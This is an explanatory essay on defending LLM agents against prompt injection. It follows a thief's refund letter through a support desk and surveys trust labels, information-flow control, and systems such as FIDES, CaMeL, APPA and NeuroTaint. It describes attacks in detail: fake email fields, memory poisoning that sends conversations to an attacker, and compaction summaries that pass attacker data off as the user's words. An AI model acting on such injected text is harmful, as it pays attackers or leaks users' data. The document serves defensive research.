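An agent must be able to identify another agent before trusting it. Each agent can sign every message it sends with its own secret key. A valid signature shows where the message came from, because only a holder of the key could have produced it. It also shows that the message was not altered in transit, because changing even one character makes the check fail.

Neither fact makes the content safe. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* that even the message's origin may no longer be explicit once the receiver has put the text into its context or memory.

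At the support desk, the orchestrator signs a task that sends the refund to the thief's account, and the account agent accepts it. The account agent would also accept a refund to the card, so this design does not block legitimate work. It stops outsiders from impersonating the orchestrator, but the thief's attack does not require impersonation.

Lowering an agent's trust once it has read untrusted content can stop the thief's refund, but it also blocks legitimate ones. The reduction has to spread to agents that read the content indirectly, such as an orchestrator that reads the mail reader's report. The mail reader therefore loses its trusted status at its first letter, the orchestrator at the first report, and the account agent at its first task. If only trusted agents may issue refunds, no customer can then get one for as long as these agents keep running. Restarting all three for each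 letter, with no notes carried over, limits the problem to a single case, but the software still blocks the legitimate refund to the card in that case.

### One label for each message

The shop could instead attach an *integrity label* to each message. The label is kept outside the text and records how far the shop trusts the text's sources. The mail reader's report would get a low label, and a record from the shop's database would get a high one. The account agent could then act on the database record without acting on the report, which the previous design did not allow.

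No single trust label is right for a message that combines values the desk may act on with one it may not. Suppose the orchestrator asks the account agent for the order's record, then writes a task that combines the price and card from the record with the complaint and new account number from the letter. A low label on this task blocks the refund to the card, while a high label, given because the price and card are genuine, also lets the thief's account number through.

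Even the original email combines data from different sources. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides an email into fields that the mail service supplies, such as the sender and the message's identifier, and fields that an outsider controls completely, such as the subject and body. If the shop consistently split its messages so that each had only one source, it would end up with a label on every value.

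### Labels on data items

A label on a data item can record who may read the item as well as how far the shop trusts its sources. The first part protects private data and the second protects actions. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write a label as a pair $(R, t)$, where $R$ is the set of permitted readers and $t$ the level of trust. When software combines two items, the result gets

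$$(R_1, t_1) \wedge (R_2, t_2) = \big(R_1 \cap R_2,\ \min(t_1, t_2)\big)$$

so it takes the lower of the two levels of trust, and only someone allowed to read both inputs may read it. The same rule extends to any number of inputs.

Four parties might read something at the support desk: the desk itself (D), the payment service (P), the sender of the mail (S) and the customer named in the order record (C). The shop could label the five items like this:

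| Item | Source | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | Mail | D, P, S | Low |
| Complaint | Mail | D, S | Low |
| New account number | Mail | D, P, S | Low |
| Price | Order record | D, P, C | High |
| Card that paid | Order record | D, P | High |

Each tool has its own requirements. The refund tool sends its arguments to the payment service, so P must be a permitted reader, and it accepts only an amount and destination of high trust. The mail tool accepts text of low trust, but the recipient must be a permitted reader. The rule then gives these results:

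| What the desk wants to produce | Inputs | Permitted readers | Trust | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to the card | Price, card | D, P | High | Goes through |
| Refund to the new account | Price, new account number | D, P | Low | Blocked |
| Reply that mentions the complaint and the price | Complaint, price | D | Low | Blocked |
| Anything that draws on all five items | All | D | Low | Blocked |

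The rule stops the thief and allows the payment to the card. It also blocks the reply, which is a mistake if the customer wrote the mail. The software treats S and C as two people because it has no evidence that they are the same person. If the customer signs in before complaining, S and C become one reader, the intersection grows to D and C, and the software can send the reply.

Software found the card to refund by looking up an order number from the letter, so on a strict reading the card and price inherit the letter's low trust. To allow the refund, the shop has to endorse this one influence with a fixed rule that a letter may select an order. Without this exception, the full tracking that Rajani and colleagues studied would block every refund that a letter prompted.

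Put side by side, the designs treat the case as follows:

| Where trust attaches | Refunds that go through | Honest work wrongly blocked | What the design misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, identified by its signature | To the card or the new account | None | The thief's account; false complaints |
| Agent, with trust lowered after reading | None | The refund to the card, and later refunds until a restart | Nothing in this case |
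| Message, with a low label on the mixed task | None | The refund to the card | Nothing in this case |
| Message, with a high label on the mixed task | To the card or the new account | None | The thief's account; false complaints |
| Data item | To the card | The reply, unless the customer has signed in | False complaints |

Labels on data items give the best results, but the last row assumes that ordinary software copies the price and the card from the record into the refund call, whereas at the support desk a model writes that call.

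### Why labels soon block nearly everything

Suppose the account agent has the letter and the order record in its context and writes a refund call containing the customer's card number. The number came from the record, but the letter may have affected which number the model chose, how much it refunded, or whether it issued a refund. *Information-flow control*, the general name for tracking labels and enforcing rules on them, requires software to keep these influences separate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open research problem, because a language model mixes all its inputs.

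Until someone solves it, the safe default is to give a model's output the combined label of everything in its context. In the example, this gives the last row of the results table, where only the desk may read the output and the output has low trust. The account agent then can't refund the card or write to the customer. Labelling each data item here gives the same result as lowering the trust of the whole agent.

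A context's label can lose trust and permitted readers but never regain them. In the example, the label starts with four readers and one step of trust to lose, and reading one letter and one record removes four of these five. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if a call fails because its trust was too low or its recipient was not a permitted reader, no further reading can unblock it, even if the new content is more trustworthy.

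The shop's check on refund destinations avoids this problem for card numbers but not for the wording of a reply, so an agent that writes many replies and reports will soon be unable to send anything.

Kravchenko and colleagues describe another earlier proposal, which passes on only the labels of inputs that appear to have influenced the output. Labels then fall more slowly, but the protection depends on estimating what influenced the model, and errors in that estimate can favour the attacker. Two systems from 2026 show the trade-offs between keeping the strict rule and relaxing it.

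### APPA: a way to continue after a block

APPA keeps the strict rule and gives the agent ways to continue working after the rule blocks a call. Before a tool runs, software outside the model works out what the context's label would be after the call and checks the tool's requirements against that label. Checking the predicted label matters for tools that both read and send data. If a tool opened a customer's record and mailed it out, a check of the context's current label would find nothing private and allow the call. When the tool returns, APPA checks the actual result before the model sees it.

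If a call fails the check, APPA looks for a permitted way to make it. The agent may have to complete a missing earlier step or get approval for this exact call. The approval works once and leaves the label unchanged. An approved program may be able to produce a cleaner version of the data, for example by removing personal details. The agent can also do the risky reading in a *child branch*, a temporary copy of itself with its own label.

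At the support desk, a child branch would read the letter. Before the child starts, the parent fixes the form of the answer, say an order number and one complaint type from a list. Software checks that the answer has this form, passes it to the parent and discards the rest of the child's transcript. The parent never reads the letter, so its own label doesn't have to fall.

A child under the thief's influence can return an answer that has the right form but is false, such as somebody else's order number. APPA therefore treats the answer as untrusted unless the operator has decided to promote it, just as the shop had to endorse order numbers earlier.

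Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 longer office tasks. With APPA switched on, no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, and the models completed 64 to 77 per cent of the tasks on AgentThreatBench and 87 to 91 per cent on Bench-Corp. On Bench-Corp, two configurations based on FIDES, an earlier labelling system, completed 36 to 46 per cent of the tasks, and 26 to 35 per cent of the attacks against them succeeded.

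The comparison with FIDES is weaker than it looks, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and acknowledge that these don't express several of Bench-Corp's rules, such as who exactly may receive a document. Their tests with parts of the system removed bear more directly on over-labelling. With one model, the full system completed 88 per cent of Bench-Corp, compared with 35 per cent without the suggested routes around a block and 56.5 per cent without child branches. All three versions stopped every attack, so strict labels were as safe without the recovery routes but prevented much of the work.

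APPA is more complex to use. Somebody has to describe each tool's effect on labels correctly, decide who may approve which exceptions, and choose which answers from child branches to promote. A mistake in any of these can let an attack through even when every check works as designed. Discarding a child branch also doesn't recall an email it has already sent. On the memory tasks in AgentThreatBench, APPA completed fewer tasks than the simpler FIDES configuration, which left the path from memory to the user unchecked.

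### NeuroTaint: estimating influence afterwards

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, relax the strict rule. Their system, NeuroTaint, examines the log of a finished run and estimates whether text from an untrusted source influenced a sensitive call, such as one that sends mail or runs code. It proceeds in stages:

1. It adds a unique code to text from an outside source, where it can, and looks for that code in the arguments of later calls.
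2. It looks for stretches of characters that the source and the arguments share.
3. It compares their meanings, to catch paraphrases, first against the whole source and then against smaller pieces of it.
4. If it finds no match, it asks a model whether the agent would still have made the call had the source contained something neutral.

The last step is for cases where outside text affects a decision but none of its wording appears in the resulting action. For example, a complaint about a kettle can lead to a refund tool call that contains only a card number and an amount.

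Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Outside text influences a sensitive call in 200 of them. NeuroTaint missed 13 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms on the rest, while FIDES missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. Their F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms (1 is perfect), were 0.928 and 0.522 respectively.

FIDES treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence that the untrusted text travelled along it. The benchmark counts this as a false alarm when the text had no effect, but the caution is deliberate in a system designed to block attacks. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark that measures only whether the agent did something unsafe, the two systems scored almost the same (0.994 and 0.993 on its basic version). The 400-scenario result shows that NeuroTaint is much better at explaining where an action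 came from, but not that it makes an agent safer.

NeuroTaint runs after the agent has finished, so it doesn't block any actions. At the support desk, it could show the shop that the account number in yesterday's refund came from a letter, but only after the £40 had gone. Its estimates also produced 13 misses, ten involving text that had changed through repeated paraphrase or storage and three involving influence on a decision. Cai and colleagues fixed the scenarios before the comparison, which is fair to both systems but doesn't show how NeuroTaint would perform against an attacker who knew its thresholds and wrote text to evade them.

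Finding an influence also doesn't show whether it was legitimate. Letters are supposed to cause refunds, so a correct NeuroTaint report would flag all the desk's refunds, including the honest ones. Cai and colleagues leave the user to decide which flagged flows are harmful.

### How summaries lose labels

Labels work only while they stay attached to the data. They are often lost during *compaction*, when a conversation grows too long for the model's context and the harness replaces the earlier turns with a model-written summary.

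*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding products Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the product inserted the resulting summary as a message from the user. The summary may repeat content from the user, documents and an attacker, and all of it carries the user's label.

Compaction, which replaces earlier messages with a summary, matters to any software that relies on the user's messages to decide what the agent may do. Progent, for example, uses a model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted calls. Fei and colleagues had a user give the landlord's account number and ask what a notice said. The attacker-written notice gave a different account number as plain information. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the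 attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91 per cent). The figure fell to 59 per cent when a stronger model wrote the permissions, and to zero when the permissions were derived from the user's own words.

Progent normally derives its permissions once per session, and a summary can't affect permissions that already exist. Fei and colleagues made it derive new permissions for each request because agents with fixed permissions completed the second of two harmless tasks in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 with new ones. So the original design avoids this attack, but it is not much use in a long session.

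The models that wrote the summaries were good at spotting planted commands. In one test, they marked the attacker's details as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept them. They rarely marked an account number that the attacker had written as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove that better models can't fully remove this weakness. Let $P_L$ be the distribution of everything the checking software reads when an honest source wrote a record, and $P_A$ the distribution when an attacker did. If $p_L$ and $p_A$ are the probabilities that the software accepts the record's value in each case, then any software that sees only the text satisfies

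$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. An honest customer who has changed banks could send the same words as the thief. For those words the distance is zero, and software that reads only the text must accept both letters equally often.

One proposed remedy keeps the user's words separate from the summary. Trusted software attaches a code, computed with a secret key, to each user message when it arrives. At compaction, the software copies those messages unchanged, and the program that decides on permissions receives either the complete list in order or nothing. The agent still reads the summary, but in 40 attacked runs none of the attacker's actions succeeded with this protection, compared with seven without it. The tests replayed benchmark sessions, and nobody has yet built the protection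 into a product.

OpenAI made a simpler change on 15 October 2026, when the reviewer that checks Codex's actions began attributing compaction summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues built a version of this filter and found that it worked as well as their own design inside a single running program. It failed when messages passed through a file the agent could edit, because an attacker could replay old messages or insert new ones there.

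Authenticating the user's words helps only with what the user has stated. At the support desk, the account number comes from a letter, so the bound still applies to it until something authenticates the letter's source. The scheme can also mark the output of trusted tools, field by field. It could mark the card number in an order record, but not a delivery note that the customer typed into the same record. Here too, trust should attach to data items rather than whole messages.

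### How stored memory loses labels

Memory has the same weakness over a longer period. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let a hostile web page or document write instructions into "Memories", the feature meant to hold the user's preferences. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. The app stored the attacker's text with the user's preferences and treated both alike.

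An agent can lose track of where hostile text came from even if it doesn't store the text word for word. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that condense a session into notes. In at least 95.8 per cent of the notes on AgentDojo, the models rewrote outside text so that it resembled the user's own history, even where the direct attack seldom worked. At the support desk, such a note might read "customer prefers refunds to the new account", and an agent that reads it next week has no reason to suspect that it came from a letter.

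*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) identifies three ways for an item to lose its origin. The agent can summarise it, a trusted tool can repeat it, or an attacker can plant several items that seem to confirm one another. The paper proves, within its formal model, that software must attach the origin when it writes the item. This fits the bound on text-only checks, since software that inspects an item later can examine only its wording.

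Several designs now store a note's origin with it. NeuroTaint saves its labels beside the text and restores them when an agent retrieves the text. *MemLineage* (2026) signs every entry and keeps a graph showing which entries a model derived from others. A signature on a note has the same limit as a signature on a message, so the protection comes from the graph. If the graph connects the note to Monday's letter, software can prevent the note from determining which account is used on Friday.

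### When the model reads the label from the text

A label also fails if the model has to find it in the text. Many agents receive an email as one block of text, with punctuation separating the sender's name, the subject and the body. A language model guesses from context where each field ends, whereas an ordinary program follows exact rules. An attacker can therefore put similar punctuation in the body to make the model mistake part of it for another field or a second email. Choi and colleagues call this *agent data injection*. The agent still does the user's task, but with a false sender, button identifier or record of something a tool did.

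The researchers demonstrated it on three browser agents (Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser) and three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports. One of the researchers told The Hacker News that the team had not heard of any shipped or planned fix.

An email to the support desk could contain what looks like a second email, from the shop's finance manager, approving the new account. The mail server's record would still show one email from a stranger. The shop's software should therefore label the email with the sender from that record and keep the label where the model can't rewrite it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states the general requirement that labels and the code that passes them on must belong to the trusted part of the system, outside the model.

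Tracking trust for every data item can keep agents from completing ordinary tasks. According to The Hacker News, one defence that tracked the origin of every piece of data stopped all of the attacks in the researchers' tests, but agents using it finished only about a third of their ordinary tasks.

### Whether anyone uses labels in production

That cost may help explain why production systems have been slow to adopt labels. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 papers and 21 production systems as of April 2026. Eight of the papers dealt with labelling data by trust, but none of the systems used it. Sixteen of the systems let users limit what an agent can reach, and 15 asked for approval while the agent worked.

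They blame a mismatch with how people think, because users would have to reason about the origins of data in far more detail than they are used to. That's a good objection to asking users for labels, but it is weaker where software assigns them. The shop's customers and staff don't need to know that text from the mailbox starts with low trust.

The survey's count of zero now needs qualifying, because developers can get label tracking from a large vendor. Kravchenko and colleagues built their FIDES configurations from mechanisms that Microsoft documents in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. However, the survey counted finished products with labels switched on, so the toolkit does not change the count.

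GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents on a code repository, assign each issue, comment and proposed change an integrity level based on the author's relationship to the project and whether the project has merged the content. A gateway removes anything below a chosen minimum level before it reaches the model. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* includes a sample configuration in which an agent that sorts new issues reads only content at the "approved" level or above.

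Filtering content by its integrity label before the model reads it is a limited use of these labels, but it avoids the problem of labelling the model's output. The agent never sees what the filter removes, so the method would not suit a support desk. GitHub's *Example* on repository maintenance recommends different integrity levels for different jobs. A workflow that changes code should read only approved or merged content, while one that looks for spam may read everything but should make no direct changes.

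Maintainers can also let an item through the filter by adding a reaction to it. The reaction approves the whole item, so a maintainer who endorses a stranger's useful bug report also admits any instruction hidden in it.

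## Keeping untrusted text from changing the plan

GitHub's filter keeps all outsiders' text away from the agent, which a support desk cannot do. A less drastic option is to let the text into the system but hide it from the model that decides what to do. The system chooses which tools to run, and in what order, before it reads anything outsiders wrote. It then takes only values from the text, such as a name or an order number, and puts them into slots already in the plan.

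A program's *control flow* is the order in which its steps run, and its *data flow* is the movement of values between those steps. Fixing the plan in advance protects the control flow, so a stranger's letter can't add a step that emails out the customer list. The data flow needs separate protection, because a planned step can still do harm with a value the stranger chose.

### The dual-model pattern

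Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant between two models. The *privileged* model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A *controller*, which is ordinary software, passes work between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work proceeds like this:

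1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email but shows the privileged model only the name VAR1.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1, and the controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and reports only that it is ready.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2 to the user.

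If the email contains a command to delete the mailbox, the quarantined model may try to obey it but has no tool to do so. The privileged model, which has the tool, never reads the command. Willison's only exception to this separation is that the quarantined model may pass on an answer from a fixed list of categories, once the controller has checked that the answer is on the list.

The support desk already implements part of this design. Its mail reader has no tools that could harm anyone, but its free-text report goes straight to the orchestrator, and Willison warns against this kind of chaining.

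He also called his own proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model defeats it. Two years later, researchers pointed out another gap.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans to find the notes, have the quarantined model extract both details, fetch the document and send it. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The steps still run in the planned order, but the document goes to the attacker.

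CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds a check on the values. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works:

1. A planning model that sees only the user's request writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. Where a step requires reading untrusted text, the program calls a quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.
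3. The interpreter records where each value came from, including which earlier values it derives from, and who may read it.
4. Before a tool runs, the interpreter applies that tool's policy to these records. A policy might allow mail to known addresses and ask the user about any others.

The interpreter would have a record that "Bob's address" came from the notes, so the policy could stop the document from being sent or prompt the user about it. CaMeL calls its records "capabilities", but they resemble the labels on data items more than Hardy's unforgeable references.

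The separation also helps with privacy. The company that hosts the planning model never sees the user's mail, and a smaller model on the user's own machine could read it.

CaMeL's developers say it doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and frequent approval requests wear users down. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence he had seen that didn't rely on more AI, but he was uneasy about asking ordinary users to think about security policies.

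Those policies can block a lot of work. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL with four recent models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5) on AgentDojo's Slack suite, which has 21 tasks in a simulated workplace chat. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks with the policies switched off and 4 to 6 with them on. Both versions use the two-model design, so on this suite the policies reduced task completion more than planning in advance did.

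CaMeL resisted every planted attack in these tests, even without its policies. This is weak evidence about the policies' value, since the models may have ignored attacks of a familiar kind. Zhou and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with a system of their own, and they used only one suite, which can't represent the whole benchmark.

### The refund as a fixed plan

CaMeL can plan from the user's request because it trusts the user. At the support desk, the request arrives in a stranger's letter, so the plan has to come from the shop. Refunds for damaged goods are routine enough for the shop to write the plan once:

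```
letter = read_letter()
claim  = quarantined_model(letter, returns=[order_number, complaint_type])
order  = find_order(claim.order_number)

if claim.complaint_type == "damaged" and order.can_be_refunded:
    refund(order.amount_left, to=order.card)
    send_mail(order.email, template="refund issued")
else:
    send_to_employee(letter, order)
```

The quarantined model must choose the complaint type from a fixed list, and ordinary software checks the form of both answers. The amount, the card and the customer's address come from the order record. The thief can still ask for the money to go to a new account, but the plan has no field for an account number, so the request fails even if no model detects that it is suspicious.

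A hostile letter can still influence this plan in several ways:

- **It can supply a false value.** The thief can quote another customer's order number, and the shop will then refund £40 to that customer's card. The thief gains nothing, but the shop loses the money. If the shop added a field for a new account, the thief's number would fill it, and only a separate check on the destination could stop the payment.
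- **It can choose a branch.** A false claim that the kettle arrived cracked still sends the program down the refund branch.
- **It can bias a summary.** The plan gives the employee the original letter. If a model summarised it instead, the thief could word the letter so that the summary described the new account as already verified.

Restricting the form of an answer limits how much information an attacker can pass through it. A choice from $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so a choice from four complaint types carries at most two. One bit can still be enough to release £40 if the answer determines whether the agent makes the payment.

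### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

The refund plan works because the shop can foresee both branches. But a request like "Do the tasks due today on my to-do list" might require almost any tool, and the planner can't tell which until it reads the list.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define this difference formally. A task $t$ is *data independent* if a single sequence of tool calls, with one final response, solves it whatever the data turn out to be:

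$$\bigcap_{d \in D} [\![t]\!](d) \neq \varnothing$$

Here $D$ is the set of possible starting states of the data, and $[\![t]\!](d)$ is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data are in state $d$, excluding queries to the model. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data independent, because the software can forward them without reading them. Sending the colleague a summary is also data independent if a quarantined model writes it. Checking those emails for a meeting request and adding any meeting to the calendar is data dependent.

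FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, can handle some data-dependent tasks because its planner chooses one step at a time:

1. The planner's context starts with the user's request and a trusted label.
2. When a tool returns data, software compares the label of each field with the label of the context. It stores any less trusted field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner might therefore see an email's date but not its body.
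3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or ask a quarantined model to extract something from it. The answer goes into a new variable.
4. If the planner has to know what a variable contains, it can inspect it. The contents then enter the context and lower its label.
5. Before each call, software checks the label of the context that produced the call, and the label of each argument, against the tool's policy. A messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message.

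Because of this last check, FIDES can send a summary of strangers' mail without letting the mail determine who receives it. An attacker can still manipulate the summary's text. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email with planted instructions to produce an empty summary. A stricter policy could also require the message text to be trusted, but the agent could then never send such a summary.

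For the calendar task, the quarantined model first answers yes or no, and the planner inspects that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without seeing its contents. Even a yes or no from a stranger's email is untrusted, so strict labels would block the calendar call. FIDES can add the answer's type to its label, which lets a policy accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted free text. This is a form of endorsement, and an attacker could still use an email to create a false meeting.

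FIDES also allows a small leak by design. Someone who can see which tools ran may infer something about the private data that led the agent to choose them. Costa and colleagues decided that preventing this would rule out too many useful actions.

### What FIDES costs on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four AgentDojo suites, with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. The table gives results for GPT-4o without attacks. "Checks" means software enforced the label policies. An ordinary agent's planner reads every tool result directly.

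| Suite | Share of tasks that are data dependent | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With each suite weighted equally, average completion fell from 84 per cent for the unprotected agent to 50 per cent for FIDES. Blocked calls caused less than half of this loss. Even with its checks switched off, FIDES averaged only 61 per cent, because GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. The stronger reasoning model o1 handled variables much better, and with o1 and no checks, FIDES was only 6.3 percentage points behind the ordinary agent.

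Travel is the exception in the table because its policies let many tools run even after the agent has read untrusted text, provided no private data leaks. The checks therefore did not reduce the ordinary agent's performance, while FIDES still had to manage its variables. Replacing GPT-4o with o1 raised FIDES's score on that suite from 41 to 68 per cent.

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. These counts reflect a manual review; AgentDojo's own scoring still recorded three successes against FIDES with checks. The reviewers excluded some cases because the policy allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message that contained no link and leaked no private data. A count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, and a company at greater risk from false messages would need stricter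 policies.

Some of the lost tasks had to fail. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are supposed to prevent.

In one of the successes, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner saw a large payment, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's untrusted description. The policy allowed this because the benchmark labelled the amount as trusted. In a real bank account, whoever sends a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider could have triggered the change. A builder has to label numbers by who can choose them, even when they can't carry instructions.

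### Planning around the policies

FIDES checks each call against policies that its planner isn't given. The planner may therefore read an email it didn't need and then no longer be allowed to finish the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with Prudentia, which builds on FIDES.

Prudentia gives the planner the label of its context and the policy on each tool. Before the planner inspects a variable, it must write down why it needs the contents and which calls it expects to make afterwards. The planner can also ask the user to endorse the data instead of approving each later action. If an email contains ten to-do items that each require a protected tool, the user can give one endorsement instead of ten approvals.

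Kolluri and colleagues also object to how researchers usually measure the cost of such defences. They compare a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that may do anything, although real products often ask a person before a consequential action. The fairer measure, they argue, is how much an agent completes with a given amount of human help:

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ human interventions each}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

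For an ordinary agent, they count an intervention at every consequential call. For FIDES and Prudentia, they count one only when a call fails the policy check or the agent asks for an endorsement. With GPT-5, they found these results on AgentDojo:

| Agent | Completed with no human help | Completed with unlimited help | Interventions across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
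| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia working alone completed as many tasks as the ordinary agent did with a person approving every consequential call. This is good evidence that much of the apparent drawback of a protected plan comes from poor planning. But the result depends on a capable model, because with GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks alone than FIDES did (42.5 against 50.3 per cent). Prudentia is also more expensive to run because of its longer instructions and extra planning steps. With GPT-4o, a task cost roughly four to ten times as much as with an ordinary agent that had label checks, though still less than seven cents.

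The experiment assumed that people approve legitimate requests and refuse malicious ones. That assumption matters more for endorsements than for approvals because a mistaken approval allows one call, while a mistaken endorsement admits the whole email, as a maintainer's reaction does on GitHub.

### Letting the reading agent use tools

A quarantined model with no tools is safe but can't follow up on what it reads. Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, gives the quarantined model tools and uses label checks to stop it from misusing them.

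An ELBA agent acts by writing programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's *type* specifies what kind of result it produces and what effects it may have on the outside world. The developer sets the type in advance, and software rejects any program that doesn't match before it can run. If the developer asks for an integer, a program that deletes the server's files and then returns an integer fails the check. An agent can start sub-agents under the same or tighter restrictions.

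To handle untrusted text, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library that attaches a label to a running computation. Reading from an untrusted source lowers the label, and a tool cannot run if the label is too low for it. The planner can have a sub-agent with its own label do the reading, much like a child branch in APPA. The sub-agent uses the tools its lowered label still permits and returns a sealed result. The planner can pass this result to another tool without opening it, so the planner's label stays high.

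This applies David C's recommendation that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. At the support desk, the agent reading a letter could look up the shop's public returns policy to interpret a complaint, but any refund call it made would fail.

With its policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. The two systems enforced different policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of letting the reading agent use tools. The sample is also small. For Opus 4.8, the 95 per cent interval for ELBA's advantage runs from 7.4 percentage points behind CaMeL to 34.1 ahead. ELBA also took about three times as long, because it calls models repeatedly as it reads, whereas CaMeL writes one program at the start.

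Since the ordinary attacks all failed even without the policies, Zhou and colleagues tried a harsher test. They altered ELBA so that a sub-agent that read a planted instruction received it as its actual task. With the policies off, between 16 and 42 per cent of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the policies on, none succeeded in 735 runs per model. The policies again reduced task completion, which under attack was 40 to 48 per cent with them and 67 to 76 per cent without them.

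### Fixing which agent may call which

When several agents share a task, the plan also has to cover who may give work to whom. In the attacks by Triedman and colleagues, a false error report led an orchestrator to call an agent that the task didn't need. The later paper *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) proposes ControlValve to prevent this. Checking whether messages between agents fit the user's goal had proved unreliable, even with advanced models.

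Before the agents start work, ControlValve has a model draw up a graph of permitted calls and write rules for each one. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), ordinary software first rejects any call that isn't in the graph. A model then judges whether the content and context of a permitted call satisfy its rules.

The graph check guarantees only that calls left out of the graph are blocked. The second check depends on a model's judgment of content that an outsider may have influenced. The model that writes the graph and rules works from trusted information, but it may still make them too permissive, and that gap lasts for the whole task.

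In the ServiceNow case, a graph with no arrow from the agent that sorted tickets to the agent that could change records would have stopped Costello's ticket from triggering the second agent. The support desk's graph needs an arrow from the orchestrator to the account agent because legitimate refunds take that route. The thief's refund takes the same route, so the shop still has to check each refund's destination.

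*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) similarly points out that arranging agents in a fixed sequence determines which agent acts next, but also automatically passes hostile data to later agents.

### Whether the loss of flexibility is acceptable

The case against fixed plans is that people want agents to work out the details themselves. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent asked to summarise a bug report. The agent finds that the bug depends on another one and summarises both, which is probably what the user wanted. The report changed the agent's plan, as a prompt injection would, but the change was useful. A tool's documentation also has to change an agent's behaviour, or the agent could never learn to use the tool.

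An agent that changes its plan in response to untrusted text can be compared to a web page that loads code from other sites. Browsers allow this but restrict what the loaded code can do. Agents lack an equally dependable way to identify where an instruction came from and limit its effects, so a system that permits useful changes of plan also risks permitting harmful ones.

They also note that CaMeL and FIDES assume tools with a clear meaning, such as "send this message to this person". An agent that operates a web browser may have only clicks and keystrokes. A plan made of clicks and keystrokes would show very little about what the agent is about to do, and policies written at that level break easily.

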